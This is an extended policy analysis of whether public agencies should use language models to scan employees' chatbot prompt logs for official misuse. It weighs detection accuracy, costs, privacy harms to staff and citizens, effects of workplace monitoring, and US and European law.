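A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can process the text of the prompts and select conversations for a person to read. Search counts and timestamps don't include that text. In published tests, such models catch most violations of a written rule. They also flag far more innocent text than the model agency's 20 readers could review.

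### From a written rule to a human decision

The agency first has to write down what it wants the model to flag. A rule for procurement might read: "Flag a conversation in which the user asks for help giving one bidder an unfair advantage or hiding the real reason for a requirement. Do not flag product comparisons, or requirements that follow from a need the user has stated."

Software then gives the model this rule and one whole conversation, including the chatbot's answers and any attached files the agency has kept. The model returns a label from a fixed list, the words in the conversation that support the label, and a score for how closely those words fit the rule. Language models sometimes make up quotations, so an ordinary program should check that the quoted words appear in the log. The scores only rank conversations against each other, so a score of 90 out of 100 doesn't mean a 90%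 chance of misuse.

Next, the software groups the flags by user or by matter, such as a tender or a case number. One conversation with a score of 40 may not be worth reading, but five about the same tender in a fortnight probably are. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, has found abuse this way. *Clio* (2024) describes its system, which groups conversations with similar content. The system found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but its staff investigated and found that the accounts were working together. Because the system looks for patterns across many conversations, it is of little use for a single serious case, and it can't settle what a user intended.

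Software can also give the model background on the employee. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) used a model to summarise each user's entire history, then gave the model that summary when it labelled a single conversation. This might help with the licensing analyst, if earlier conversations mentioned a fraud referral. It would also mean writing a profile of every employee, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong.

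Finally, a person reads the flagged conversation, gets whatever outside records it calls for, and decides what to do.

### Keyword lists

A keyword list, the older way to search text, costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can see why it flagged a message. It can spot Social Security numbers but does badly with words that have many uses. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) tested a list of swear words on people's conversations with chatbots. In a human check of the hits, only about 16% were what the researchers were looking for. The check was small and covered the first entries in the sample instead of a random selection, so the true share could be quite different.

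"Exclude" would be a poor keyword for finding misuse in prompt logs. Staff also type it when they want a formula to exclude blank rows or a database query to exclude closed cases. A language model can distinguish those uses from a request to exclude a bidder because it also processes the surrounding words.

### The Bellingham requests, step by step

The table applies both methods to the employee's main requests to ChatGPT, as KNKX reported them. The keyword list contains "favor" and "exclude". The third column shows the result the procurement rule calls for, which a real model might not always produce.

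| The employee's request | Keyword list | Language model with the rule | What a reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a tender in the style of an earlier city one | No hit | No flag | Nothing |
| Write requirements that would "favor" VertexOne over Origin SmartCity | Hit | Flag | The final tender |
| Explain what VertexOne does that Origin SmartCity does not | No hit | No flag if read alone | The rest of the conversation |
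| Require the type of server that VertexOne uses | No hit | Possible flag | The city's technical needs |
| Require that the product not be built on another platform | No hit | No flag if read alone | Earlier messages about Origin SmartCity's software |
| Tailor that requirement to exclude Origin SmartCity "without explicitly saying so" | Hit | Flag | The final tender |

The last request shows both what the user was trying to do and that they wanted to hide it. A reviewer who saw only that request would know to open the tender documents.

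The request about platforms, however, would have looked the same as one from an honest engineer who had once been let down by a supplier's supplier, if the employee had stopped there. The evidence would then be in the procurement file, which would show that staff had already chosen a favourite and that this requirement ruled out its closest rival. An agency could let the software search procurement files as well, but that would give a monitoring system access to much more of the agency's work. Staff who know the rules can also reword their requests, so a filter will work best against people who are careless or don't think they are doing anything wrong.

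### How accurate the models are

*Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) reports the closest public test to this task. Cisneros-Velarde wrote nine workplace rules and collected 225 requests that staff might send to an AI system. The rules came from the technology industry and covered matters such as passwords and customer data. A model was correct if it approved a compliant request or named the single rule that a non-compliant request broke. The best of six models, gpt-oss-120B, scored 55%. About 53% of the requests were compliant, so approving every request would have scored almost as well.

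That score slightly understates the model's usefulness for triage, because a reader still sees a conversation flagged under the wrong rule. The same model flagged about 92% of the bad requests under at least one rule, right or wrong. But it also flagged 46% of the good ones, which is a bigger problem.

Three other tests from 2026 also measured models against written rules:

- *AdaGuard* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on two collections of examples with rules that users had defined. Its recall was 94% on one and 75% on the other, with precision of 69% and 89%.
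- *PROBE* (2026) used a model to check whether AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools, had kept to their instructions. Recall was 90%, but precision was only 24%.
- *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether a chatbot's replies followed an organisation's rules. It missed 30% of the errors, though 95% of its flags were correct.

Violations are far more common in these tests than misuse would be in an agency's log, so the false alarm rate is a better guide than precision. The rates below were calculated from each test's other published figures, except in the last row. The final column applies these rates to the model agency's million conversations a day.

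| Test | Violations flagged | Innocent items flagged | Innocent conversations flagged a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisneros-Velarde | 92% | 46% | 460,000 |
| *AdaGuard*, first collection | 94% | 42% | 420,000 |
| *AdaGuard*, second collection | 75% | 9% | 90,000 |
| *PROBE* | 90% | 73% | 730,000 |
| *Beyond Single-Policy* | 70% | 5% | 47,000 |

The better filter in the earlier calculation had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which meant 1,000 false alarms a day. Even the lowest rate in this table is 47 times as high.

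Real logs should be easier to classify than these tests. Cisneros-Velarde deliberately chose compliant requests that resembled violations, some of which used the same words as the rules. Most of an agency's log consists of spreadsheet formulas and polite emails, which a model is unlikely to flag. Developers have also released stronger models since. But nobody appears to have published a false alarm rate for a log of ordinary office work, and the tests are too small to establish a rate as low as 0.1%. Even if a model flagged none of 500 innocent conversations, the true rate could be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, which would mean 6,000 false flags a day.

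Some false alarms would be predictable. Anthropic found that its safety filters often flagged requests for help with a CV, probably because CVs contain so many personal details. Human resources staff at a public agency routinely handle such documents, so their prompts could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

### Labels, wording and language

How well a model agrees with human readers depends heavily on what it has to decide. Researchers often report this agreement as kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

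Models do well at separating work from private use. In *When Less Is More* (2026), three people and a model sorted 1,000 queries from an AI platform's logs into work-related, generic and personal, using information about each user's job. Agreement between the model and the human majority, measured by kappa, was 0.815, close to the 0.872 that the three people reached among themselves on a related measure. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 for a similar task. The most common mistake its model made was to label personal conversations as work because the user had written in a professional style. An official pursuing a private grudge would probably write in that style too, so a model could mislabel their prompts as work.

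Vague labels produce much weaker agreement. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers judged whether chatbots had completed users' tasks. They agreed on 62% of conversations (a kappa of 0.25), and the model's judgments matched one researcher's on 52% and the other's on 39%. An agency that asked a model to flag "inappropriate use" without defining it could expect similar results, and its own managers would disagree about the flags.

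A clear rule does not guarantee that a model will apply it correctly. In *PROBE*, two people disagreed about only one of 208 items, yet the model's agreement with them was close to chance. Results also vary between categories within one project. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), researchers reread every message that a model had flagged in two categories, and confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. An agency would therefore have to test the model's accuracy on each of its rules separately.

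The wording of the question can change the results considerably. When Cisneros-Velarde gave one small model the rules one at a time and asked whether each request complied, it flagged every request and scored 0%. The same model scored 45% when asked whether the request was associated with the forbidden action. Evidence on how to present the rules is mixed. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, agreement with human readers rose from 56.5% to 80.5% when the model received guidance prepared for the particular query instead of the organisation's full set of rules, which suggests using short, specific rules. But Cisneros-Velarde's best model did twice as well with all nine rules in one prompt as with one at a time. An agency should therefore try several arrangements on its own examples before choosing one.

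There is less evidence on how language affects accuracy. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, the model's labels were right for 94% of the Indian conversations and 84% of the Nigerian ones. The test used only about 50 conversations from each country, so the gap is about five conversations and could be chance. The human reader also worked from English translations of the Urdu and Portuguese conversations, so the test could have missed errors that arose in translation.

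The evidence of bias is much stronger for hate speech filters. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial services. The services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. They flagged too much writing about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including replies to abuse, and missed hateful messages that avoided obvious words. The paper also cites earlier research in which other models associated features of African American English with hate speech. A filter like these would flag staff in a civil rights office who paste in complaints of racist abuse as part of their job.

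The effect of conversation length is harder to judge because these tests mostly used single requests or short extracts. The human readers in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* saw each message with the three before it. That would have been enough context to recognise the request to exclude Origin SmartCity as misuse, but not to spot an employee who names a favourite supplier in February and drafts the requirements in March.

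### What it costs

Anthropic's system cost $48.81 to run on 100,000 conversations in 2024, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, the model agency would pay roughly $490 a day for its million conversations. Checking a long conversation and its attachments against several rules takes more computing than summarizing it, but even at 20 times the price, the bill would be about $10,000 a day. Human readers paid $60 an hour and spending two minutes on each conversation would cost $2 per conversation, or $2 million a day.

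So the agency could afford to have software process every prompt, but not to carry out the resulting investigations if the false alarm rate were similar to that in the tests.

### Document review in litigation

Lawyers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. In an American lawsuit, each side has to search its files for documents the other side is entitled to see, and a large case can involve millions of files. Software has helped sort them since well before chatbots, and the parties need a way to show that it found most of the documents it should have.

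The usual way to measure such a tool's accuracy is to have an expert check a random sample. In a 2026 study, the law firm Redgrave tested a language-model tool from the software company Relativity on 45,004 documents from opioid lawsuits. An expert read 1,000 documents chosen at random and judged 73 of them relevant. The tool had flagged 64 of the 73, so its estimated recall was 87.7%, with a margin of error from 78% to 94%. It had also flagged about 160 of the other 927, so its precision was 28.6% and its false alarm rate was about 17%.

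Redgrave reported that the tool had easily beaten Relativity's older machine-learning product, which had a recall of 64.4%. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and found the comparison unfair. The older product's figure counted only documents that a team of junior lawyers had also approved, while the language model's figure counted everything it flagged. When the junior lawyers had the final say in both cases, the older product found 64% of the relevant documents and the language model found 59.5%. Without the lawyers, the older product found 97% and the language model 88%, but the older product did so by putting about three-quarters of the collection forward for review.

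The language model's recall fell from 88% to under 60% once people checked its flags. The junior lawyers rejected many documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents the lawyers had accepted. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which professional reviewers disagreed at least as much, and one in which the same expert reached different decisions on a second reading, so they don't treat either side as simply wrong. An agency that bought a filter with 90% recall might likewise lose a third of the cases when its own readers dismissed them.

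The sampling method is poorly suited to finding official misuse. It worked here because 7.3% of the documents were relevant, but at the model agency's assumed base rate, the team of 20 would need about six years to come across 73 cases. Litigation software has found rarer targets than Redgrave's. In 2009 tests on 569,034 emails, between 0.3% and 1.5% were relevant, and the software's precision ranged from 67% to 88%. But even 0.3% is 300 times the assumed rate of misuse.

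Cormack and Grossman also trained an older kind of program on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions. It performed about as well as the language model and, after less than an hour of preparation, ran in eight seconds on ordinary computers. They helped develop this method, so they have a stake in the result, though Redgrave supplied the data and others could repeat the test. An agency would find the method hard to use at first because it learns from examples, and the agency would have hardly any confirmed cases of misuse. A language model can start from a written rule instead. If reviewers confirmed enough cases over several years, the older method might become cheaper.

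### Staff messages in financial firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) requires brokerage firms in the United States to review their employees' business correspondence and to have written procedures for doing so. Firms have traditionally relied on keyword lists and random samples. The usual complaint about these systems is that they produce too many false alarms.

One reason to have language models read prompts first appears in the documentation for Microsoft Purview, a widely sold set of compliance tools that includes a product for this kind of review. Microsoft warns that six of its filters, including those for improper gifts, money laundering and stock manipulation, can pick up large volumes of newsletters and other bulk email. This can happen because an article about bribery, for example, uses the vocabulary of bribery. Firms can exclude mass mailings, but an agency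 can't fix its prompt log as easily, because staff constantly paste in other people's words, such as news articles and complaints from the public. A filter may treat those words as the employee's own.

Financial firms have another advantage, because a message about an improper payment has a recipient who may report it or keep a copy. A prompt goes only to a chatbot, so misuse that the review misses is less likely to be discovered another way.

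### What workplace products claim to detect

Purview now covers chatbots as well. Microsoft says it can check prompts and responses in Copilot, and lists ChatGPT Enterprise and the business version of Claude among the other products it supports. Customers choose which tests to apply, from keywords to language-model filters, and can collect every interaction if they have the storage. Usernames appear as codes by default. When text matches a rule, the system creates separate entries for prompts and responses, which is awkward for cases like Bellingham that make sense only as a whole conversation.

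Some of the ready-made filters sound relevant to official misuse. One covers procurement, but it detects discussion of bidding and purchasing, so an honest purchasing manager would trigger it every day. The filter for regulatory collusion is more promising because it looks for messages that may break anti-collusion rules, including attempts to conceal sensitive information. It works only in English and needs at least six words. The Bellingham employee's last request had 12 words, but it is impossible to tell from the description whether the filter would have flagged it.

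Microsoft also offers a ready-made policy called "Risky AI usage" in its clouds for US government customers, including the Defense Department (Microsoft, 2025). The policy is meant to find prompts with "sensitive information or risky intent". Microsoft's fuller description focuses on visits to AI websites and on sensitive information in prompts and answers. Treasury and GSA are also mainly concerned with sensitive information.

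Purview's triage agent comes closest to the method described here. It accepts custom written instructions, and Microsoft's *Insider Risk Management triage agent* claims that it evaluates both content and "potential intent". According to Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent*, it sorts alerts into "Needs Attention" and "Less Urgent". Analysts can correct it, and their corrections influence how it sorts later alerts about the same user under the same policy. This will save time when a fraud investigator's ordinary work keeps triggering alerts, but it could also lower the priority of a real alert about an employee whom analysts have cleared several times.

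These are all the supplier's own claims, and the descriptions give no figures for recall or precision. No independent test of Purview on chatbot prompts appears to be public. Hartmann and colleagues tested a different Microsoft product, Azure Content Moderator, on hate speech. Microsoft tells customers not to rely on its ready-made filters alone for detection. An agency considering Purview could ask for a trial on its own old logs, with invented examples of misuse added.

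### The missing test

No public test appears to target misuse by officials. Cisneros-Velarde believed his collection was the first for checking users' requests against an organisation's rules, but it does not cover favouring a bidder or punishing a critic.

Anyone building such a test would have to search for misuse, because a random sample would contain almost none. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports this problem in a check of how well a model identified online studies that had told participants not to use AI. The random sample of 100 tasks contained too few examples, so the researchers read all 73 submissions that the model had flagged and confirmed 61. This gave them a precision of 84% but no estimate of recall.

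A useful dataset would need at least the following:

- **Innocent conversations.** With 10,000 of them, a filter with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would make about ten mistakes, just enough for a rough estimate. The logs that Bellingham and Everett released could supply some, since they are already public.
- **Misuse.** With 200 invented or adapted cases, a measured recall of 90% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The cases should cover different kinds of misuse, from personal look-ups to retaliation.
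- **Matched pairs.** The licensing analyst's conversation should appear twice with identical wording, once with a record showing a fraud referral and once with a petition. The test should not reward a filter that sees only the prompts for guessing which is which.
- **Difficult innocent work.** Examples include investigators who paste in lists of names and managers who draft lawful dismissal letters.
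- **Independent labels.** At least two people who know the relevant rules should judge each conversation without seeing the other's answer or the model's, and the dataset should record where they disagree.

Part of the dataset would have to stay private, or developers could tune their products to it. The dataset would also need regular updates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system for online content in which a model must reach a minimum standard on examples labelled by experts before anyone uses its results. The operators repeat the check to catch changes in the rules, the content or the model. In their internal tests, the model came within about 0.5% of human reviewers on a combined measure of precision and recall. A model can thus match human reviewers when the task is well defined and the examples are good, but an agency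 starting on official misuse lacks both a clear definition and good examples.

### When the reader sees the label first

In many of these studies, the people who checked the model's work did not know what label it had given. But a reader at an agency would see the conversation already labelled "procurement: favouring a bidder", with a score of 92 and the incriminating words highlighted.

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have the information to reject it, which psychologists call automation bias. A reader who sees the licensing analyst's conversation under the heading "retaliation" may find the 14 names sinister, though the same text would look like routine work without the heading. Readers may also check only the highlighted passage and miss something in the rest of the conversation.

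Frequent false alarms instead lead readers to ignore flags, as Axelsson warned. Readers in the same team could trust the highest scores too much and barely look at the others.

An agency can test whether the model's label and score influence readers by hiding both on a random tenth of the flagged conversations until readers have recorded a decision. If readers upheld flags twice as often when they could see the score, the score would be influencing their judgement. The agency could also deliberately give some innocent conversations a high score and count how many the readers uphold. It would have to tell readers in advance that it runs such tests, and remove the false scores before anyone contacted the employee concerned.

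## What monitoring does to staff, and what the law allows

A prompt log that an agency keeps to catch official misuse will also record its employees' illnesses, doubts and private plans. Suppose the licensing analyst, after preparing her nine inspection notices, begins to suspect that the 14 names came from the petition against the head of her department. She asks the chatbot whether an agency may pick businesses for inspection because of their owners' politics, has it draft a complaint to the inspector general, and asks whether she should talk to her union first. She also asks whether her blood pressure tablets could be keeping her awake.

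Her messages may be the best evidence that the inspections were improper. But if the manager who supplied the list could open the log, he would learn of her plan to report him before she had sent anything.

### What people tell chatbots

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used a classifier to find personal health information in about 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. Much of it was fairly mild, such as diets, workouts and sleep, but about 3.6% of all the conversations, or some 6,500, exposed things like detailed clinical histories and stigmatised conditions.

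*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counted conversation turns instead. Users disclosed something about family or friends in 12.8% of turns, about health in 11.7%, and about their personal views and feelings in 10.7%. In a survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 12.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT for legal guidance and 26.7% for mental health support.

People seldom tell a chatbot who they are, but their requests can still identify them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examined 1.24 million user messages and found personal information in 34.5%, although only 1.5% stated the user's age and 0.3% the user's gender. Most of the identifying information came from the context of the requests. A colleague who reads a log with the names removed could likewise identify the writer from a mention of a project, a boss or a bad back.

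Software that searches for names and numbers misses much of the sensitive material. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, whose users got free chatbot access in return for sharing their data. A commercial detector found names or other identifying details in over 70%, though some of the names belonged to fictional characters. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic that such detectors are not built to find, such as drug use or sexual preferences. WildChat required no account, and Mireshghallah and colleagues warn that it may have attracted people who wanted to hide what they were doing.

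All these studies were of the general public. Government staff who know that their employer keeps a log will probably reveal less, but they will still reveal some personal information. The Bellingham and Everett logs included cover letters for other jobs. The model agency's reviewers read 250,000 innocent conversations each year. If only 1% of those mentioned the employee's health, the reviewers would read about a colleague's health 2,500 times a year.

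No one knows how often staff use a work chatbot to draft a complaint or prepare for a union meeting. Such conversations are presumably rare, but a single one can end an employee's career if the wrong person reads it.

### The citizens in the log

An employee can decide not to ask a work chatbot about her medication, but a benefit applicant can't choose whether she pastes in his letter, and he will probably never know that a reviewer read it.

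Routine tasks put a lot of personal information into the log. *Trust No Bot* found identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. An office that serves many people who don't speak the local language might translate their letters all day. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian hospitals where staff had entered patients' data into ChatGPT, without the patients' consent, to write clinical reports. An agency's own chatbot keeps such text away from public services like ChatGPT, but the log still creates a second copy of it.

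A record copied into a prompt log may lose the access restrictions that protected the original. A database may let only the assigned caseworker open a file, but once the caseworker pastes it into a chatbot, anyone who can search the prompt log can find it. A dishonest reviewer could then look up a neighbour in the log without using the database. So the prompt log needs its own access log, and someone has to check that too.

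### What happens to monitored workers

In 2022, two research teams pooled existing studies of electronic monitoring at work, and neither found that it improves performance. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers. Monitoring was associated with higher stress whatever form it took. Workers' attitudes were better where employers monitored openly and less invasively.

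*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) reports correlations based on 70 samples. A correlation can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
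| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or wasting resources | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between workers. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect matters when people live with it for years. Their figure for stress may also be too low, because the correlation was 0.16 in real workplaces and zero in laboratories. In one laboratory experiment on monitoring, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is too short to show much about how years of monitoring affect workers.

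Most of this research concerns productivity tracking, and half the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier. The finding on performance hardly matters for misuse review, which isn't meant to make anyone work faster. The effects on stress and satisfaction may also be weaker. Job satisfaction suffered most where monitoring came with performance targets (−0.25) or feedback (−0.31), although each figure rests on only two samples. A misuse review sets no targets, and reviewers would never contact most staff. However, prompt logs can reveal that an employee is ill or looking for another job, which keystroke counts can't. It is therefore unclear whether staff would find a prompt review more or less stressful than keystroke counting.

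The result on counterproductive behaviour is more relevant to misuse review, and it is discouraging for anyone hoping to deter misuse, because monitoring was associated with more of this behaviour. However, the result comes from only 11 samples, and employers may monitor more closely where staff already misbehave.

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2022) describes two studies. In a survey of more than 100 American employees, those who were monitored reported more rule-breaking, including stealing equipment and deliberately working slowly. To test whether monitoring was the cause, the researchers then gave about 200 workers tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. Thiel and colleagues attribute this to people feeling less responsible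 for their own conduct when they know someone is watching. They also found that the effect shrinks when employees feel that their employer treats them fairly, according to a repost of the article by the consultancy EQ Consultants.

This is hard to reconcile with the simple deterrence formula, in which a higher chance of detection can only reduce misuse. Both could be partly right. An official who is thinking of selling information may well consider the chance of being caught, while a colleague who feels distrusted may stop caring about a minor rule. Workers who cheat on a one-off task also risk far less than a civil servant who could lose a pension. Thiel's experiment is a good reason not to assume that prompt review deters serious misuse, though I would not conclude from it that review increases such misuse.

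### Staff who avoid a visible tool

People also use AI less when someone can see them using it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 American freelancers sorted images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's opinion of them helped decide who would get better-paid work. When the evaluator saw only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, the rate fell to 26.2%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

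The workers had reason to worry. Almog later had some of them rate each other, with pay that depended only on picking accurate colleagues. On average, they still penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. But the evaluators saw a count of uses, and nobody read what anyone had typed, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people react when the text can be reviewed.

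Nirschl and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary chatbot use, surveying 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. People with greater privacy concerns used it less often and for fewer kinds of task. This pattern was strongest where the employer had no AI policy, which suggests that clear rules may reassure people. But the survey measured general concern about privacy, not concern about the employer.

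Whether monitoring pushes staff onto private tools is harder to establish. Fortune (2025) reported a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. Many of those workers may have had no official tool. TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security* covers motives more directly. Among senior staff who used unapproved AI, 23% cited concern about monitoring by their manager, and 24% worried that the organisation would see how often they used AI. TrustedTech sells technology services to businesses, so its figures are weak evidence.

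An agency could test whether prompt review drives employees from its official chatbot to public ones by announcing the review in some offices a few months before others. It could then compare how much each group used the official chatbot and how often the agency's network recorded visits to public ones. This comparison would miss employees who used public chatbots on their own phones.

### Monitoring that reached critics

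In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began monitoring the computers of five of its scientists who reviewed medical devices. Several had complained to Congress and to the incoming Obama administration that managers were pushing through devices that were unsafe or did not work. The FDA said it was trying to find out who had leaked manufacturers' confidential information.

The New York Times reported in 2012 that the software recorded the scientists' keystrokes and took images of their screens. It captured their messages to congressional staff, lawyers and journalists, some while the scientists were still writing them. The scale became public because a contractor had posted about 80,000 pages of the material on a public website, apparently by mistake.

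The health department's inspector general concluded in 2014 that the FDA had reasonable grounds to worry about a leak, but should have considered beforehand whether such intrusive monitoring was appropriate and lawful. The case is more troubling for prompt review than an act of revenge would be, because leaking trade secrets is official misuse that an agency may properly investigate, yet the software collected everything, including the scientists' complaints. A prompt log would hold the same kind of unfinished drafts without the agency installing special software.

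More recent allegations involve AI. Political appointees reportedly told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was using AI to search staff communications, including Microsoft Teams, for language hostile to President Trump or Musk. Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* (April 2025) attributed this account to two people with knowledge of the matter. One manager reportedly warned staff: "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do."

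Reuters could not confirm that anyone had used the AI. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to its questions. After publication, the EPA said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE". This statement did not directly address whether the agency was using AI to watch staff. Common Dreams relayed a separate Guardian account in which an employee said managers had described the scanning at a staff meeting. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, opened an investigation into alleged monitoring at the EPA and the Department of Veterans Affairs (EPIC, 2025).

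The warning could have had much the same effect on staff as actual monitoring, even if the system never existed. The EPA had put nearly 600 employees on leave since January, so staff had good reason to take the warning seriously. *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes a former federal employee who said that scrutiny had always been part of the job but "now, the stakes are higher".

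Turning misuse review into a search for critics takes very little technical work. A language model that flags requests to favour a bidder works from a written rule, and whoever controls the rule can replace it with one about criticism of the president. The model would probably detect critics more reliably than bid-rigging, because critics usually name the politician and people who rig a tender try to hide it.

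### The law in the United States

The Constitution gives American public employees modest protection against searches by their employer. The leading case on electronic messages is *City of Ontario v. Quon*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2010. Jeff Quon, a police sergeant in California, repeatedly exceeded the monthly limit on his work pager. His chief wanted to know whether the limit was too low for police work, so the department obtained two months of messages. Many were private, and some were sexually explicit.

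The Court assumed, without deciding, that Quon could reasonably expect privacy in the messages. It still upheld the search because the department had a legitimate work-related purpose and the search was not excessive for that purpose. The investigator looked at only two months of messages and excluded those Quon sent off duty. The Court also rejected the argument that the department had to use the least intrusive method available.

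A review of one employee's prompts after a specific complaint would probably pass this test, especially if a login notice told employees that the agency may read their prompts, since that weakens any claim to privacy. *Quon* gives less guidance on software that scans every employee's conversations daily without a particular question to answer.

The First Amendment adds little protection for most work prompts. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that it does not protect statements public employees make as part of their official duties. That rule may well cover an analyst who tells a chatbot that a new policy is foolish while drafting a memo about it.

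Whistleblower law gives staff more protection, but mainly against what happens after someone has read the log. The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids federal agencies from punishing most employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe is a breach of law, gross waste or an abuse of authority. In *Sistek v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a retaliatory investigation is not, by itself, one of the personnel actions the Act covers. So a manager who had the licensing analyst's prompts searched out of spite might not violate the Act until he demoted or dismissed her. Her protection is also uncertain because she had only drafted her complaint and had not yet disclosed anything to a person.

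The FDA affair led the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, to warn agencies in June 2012 that monitoring aimed at employees' confidential disclosures to the office or to an inspector general was highly problematic. It urged them to check that their monitoring policies did not discourage such disclosures. An agency that scans every prompt would have trouble following that advice, because it cannot recognise a draft complaint until software or a person has examined it.

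### The law in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights sets a more demanding test. Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in Romania, used a Yahoo Messenger account to communicate with his company's customers. In July 2007 his employer recorded his messages for just over a week and printed 45 pages of them, including intimate exchanges with his fiancée. It then dismissed him for private use of the account. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the court's Grand Chamber held by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. It said that an employer may restrict private messages at work but cannot reduce an employee's private social life there to zero.

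| Question | *Quon* | *Bărbulescu* |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the employer look? | A legitimate work-related purpose is enough | Reading content needs a weightier reason than recording who wrote to whom |
| Did the employee know? | Notice weakens the claim to privacy | The employer should give clear notice before monitoring starts |
| How much did it read? | The search must not be excessive for its purpose | Courts weigh the amount, the duration and the number of readers |
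| Was there a gentler way? | The employer need not choose it | Courts must consider whether one was possible |
| What happened to the employee? | Not a separate part of the test | Courts weigh the consequences |

Bărbulescu worked for a private company. A public agency's monitoring is an act of the state, so it also needs a basis in law. In *Copland v. United Kingdom* (2007), the court found a violation because a public college had monitored an employee's phone, email and internet use without that legal basis.

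Neither judgment settles whether software that scans a message has "read" it. The court came closer to an answer in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case about bulk interception by intelligence agencies. It treated automated collection as an interference with privacy that grows more serious as the material moves towards review by a human analyst. By that reasoning, automated triage of prompt logs would still interfere with staff privacy, and the conversations it flagged would need the strongest safeguards.

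The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies. Employees' consent is rarely a sound basis for monitoring, because few feel free to refuse, so a public agency would usually have to rely on a legal duty or its public task. The GDPR gives extra protection to health information, political opinions and trade union membership, all of which a prompt log is likely to contain. An agency will usually have to assess the risks in writing before it monitors staff on a large scale. But the GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data secure, and too little monitoring can breach that duty. The Dutch regulator, for example, fined two hospitals for checking their access logs too seldom.

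The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, which would probably include software that scores employees' conversations for misuse. The employer would have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using the software and assign competent people to oversee it, but these duties do not apply yet. The Act already bans most systems that infer emotions at work. The European Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it apparently would not cover a program that searched prompts for hostility to a minister. Human rights and data protection law would still restrict such a program.

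The EU's Whistleblower Directive forbids retaliation and requires organisations to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. If an employee can show that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove the two were unconnected. As in the United States, these protections apply most clearly once she has made a report, but a prompt log can expose her while she is still preparing it.

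### Should an agency log everything?

Officials can refuse people a permit or send inspectors, and the people affected can't switch to another government. So, unlike a private company's customers, the public has a claim to a record of how officials use their tools. The record matters most to people who can't tell that an official has wronged them, such as the nine business owners on the analyst's list or the losing bidder in Bellingham. A full log can also clear a wrongly accused employee, or show that a manager asked a chatbot for a pretext to punish a critic.

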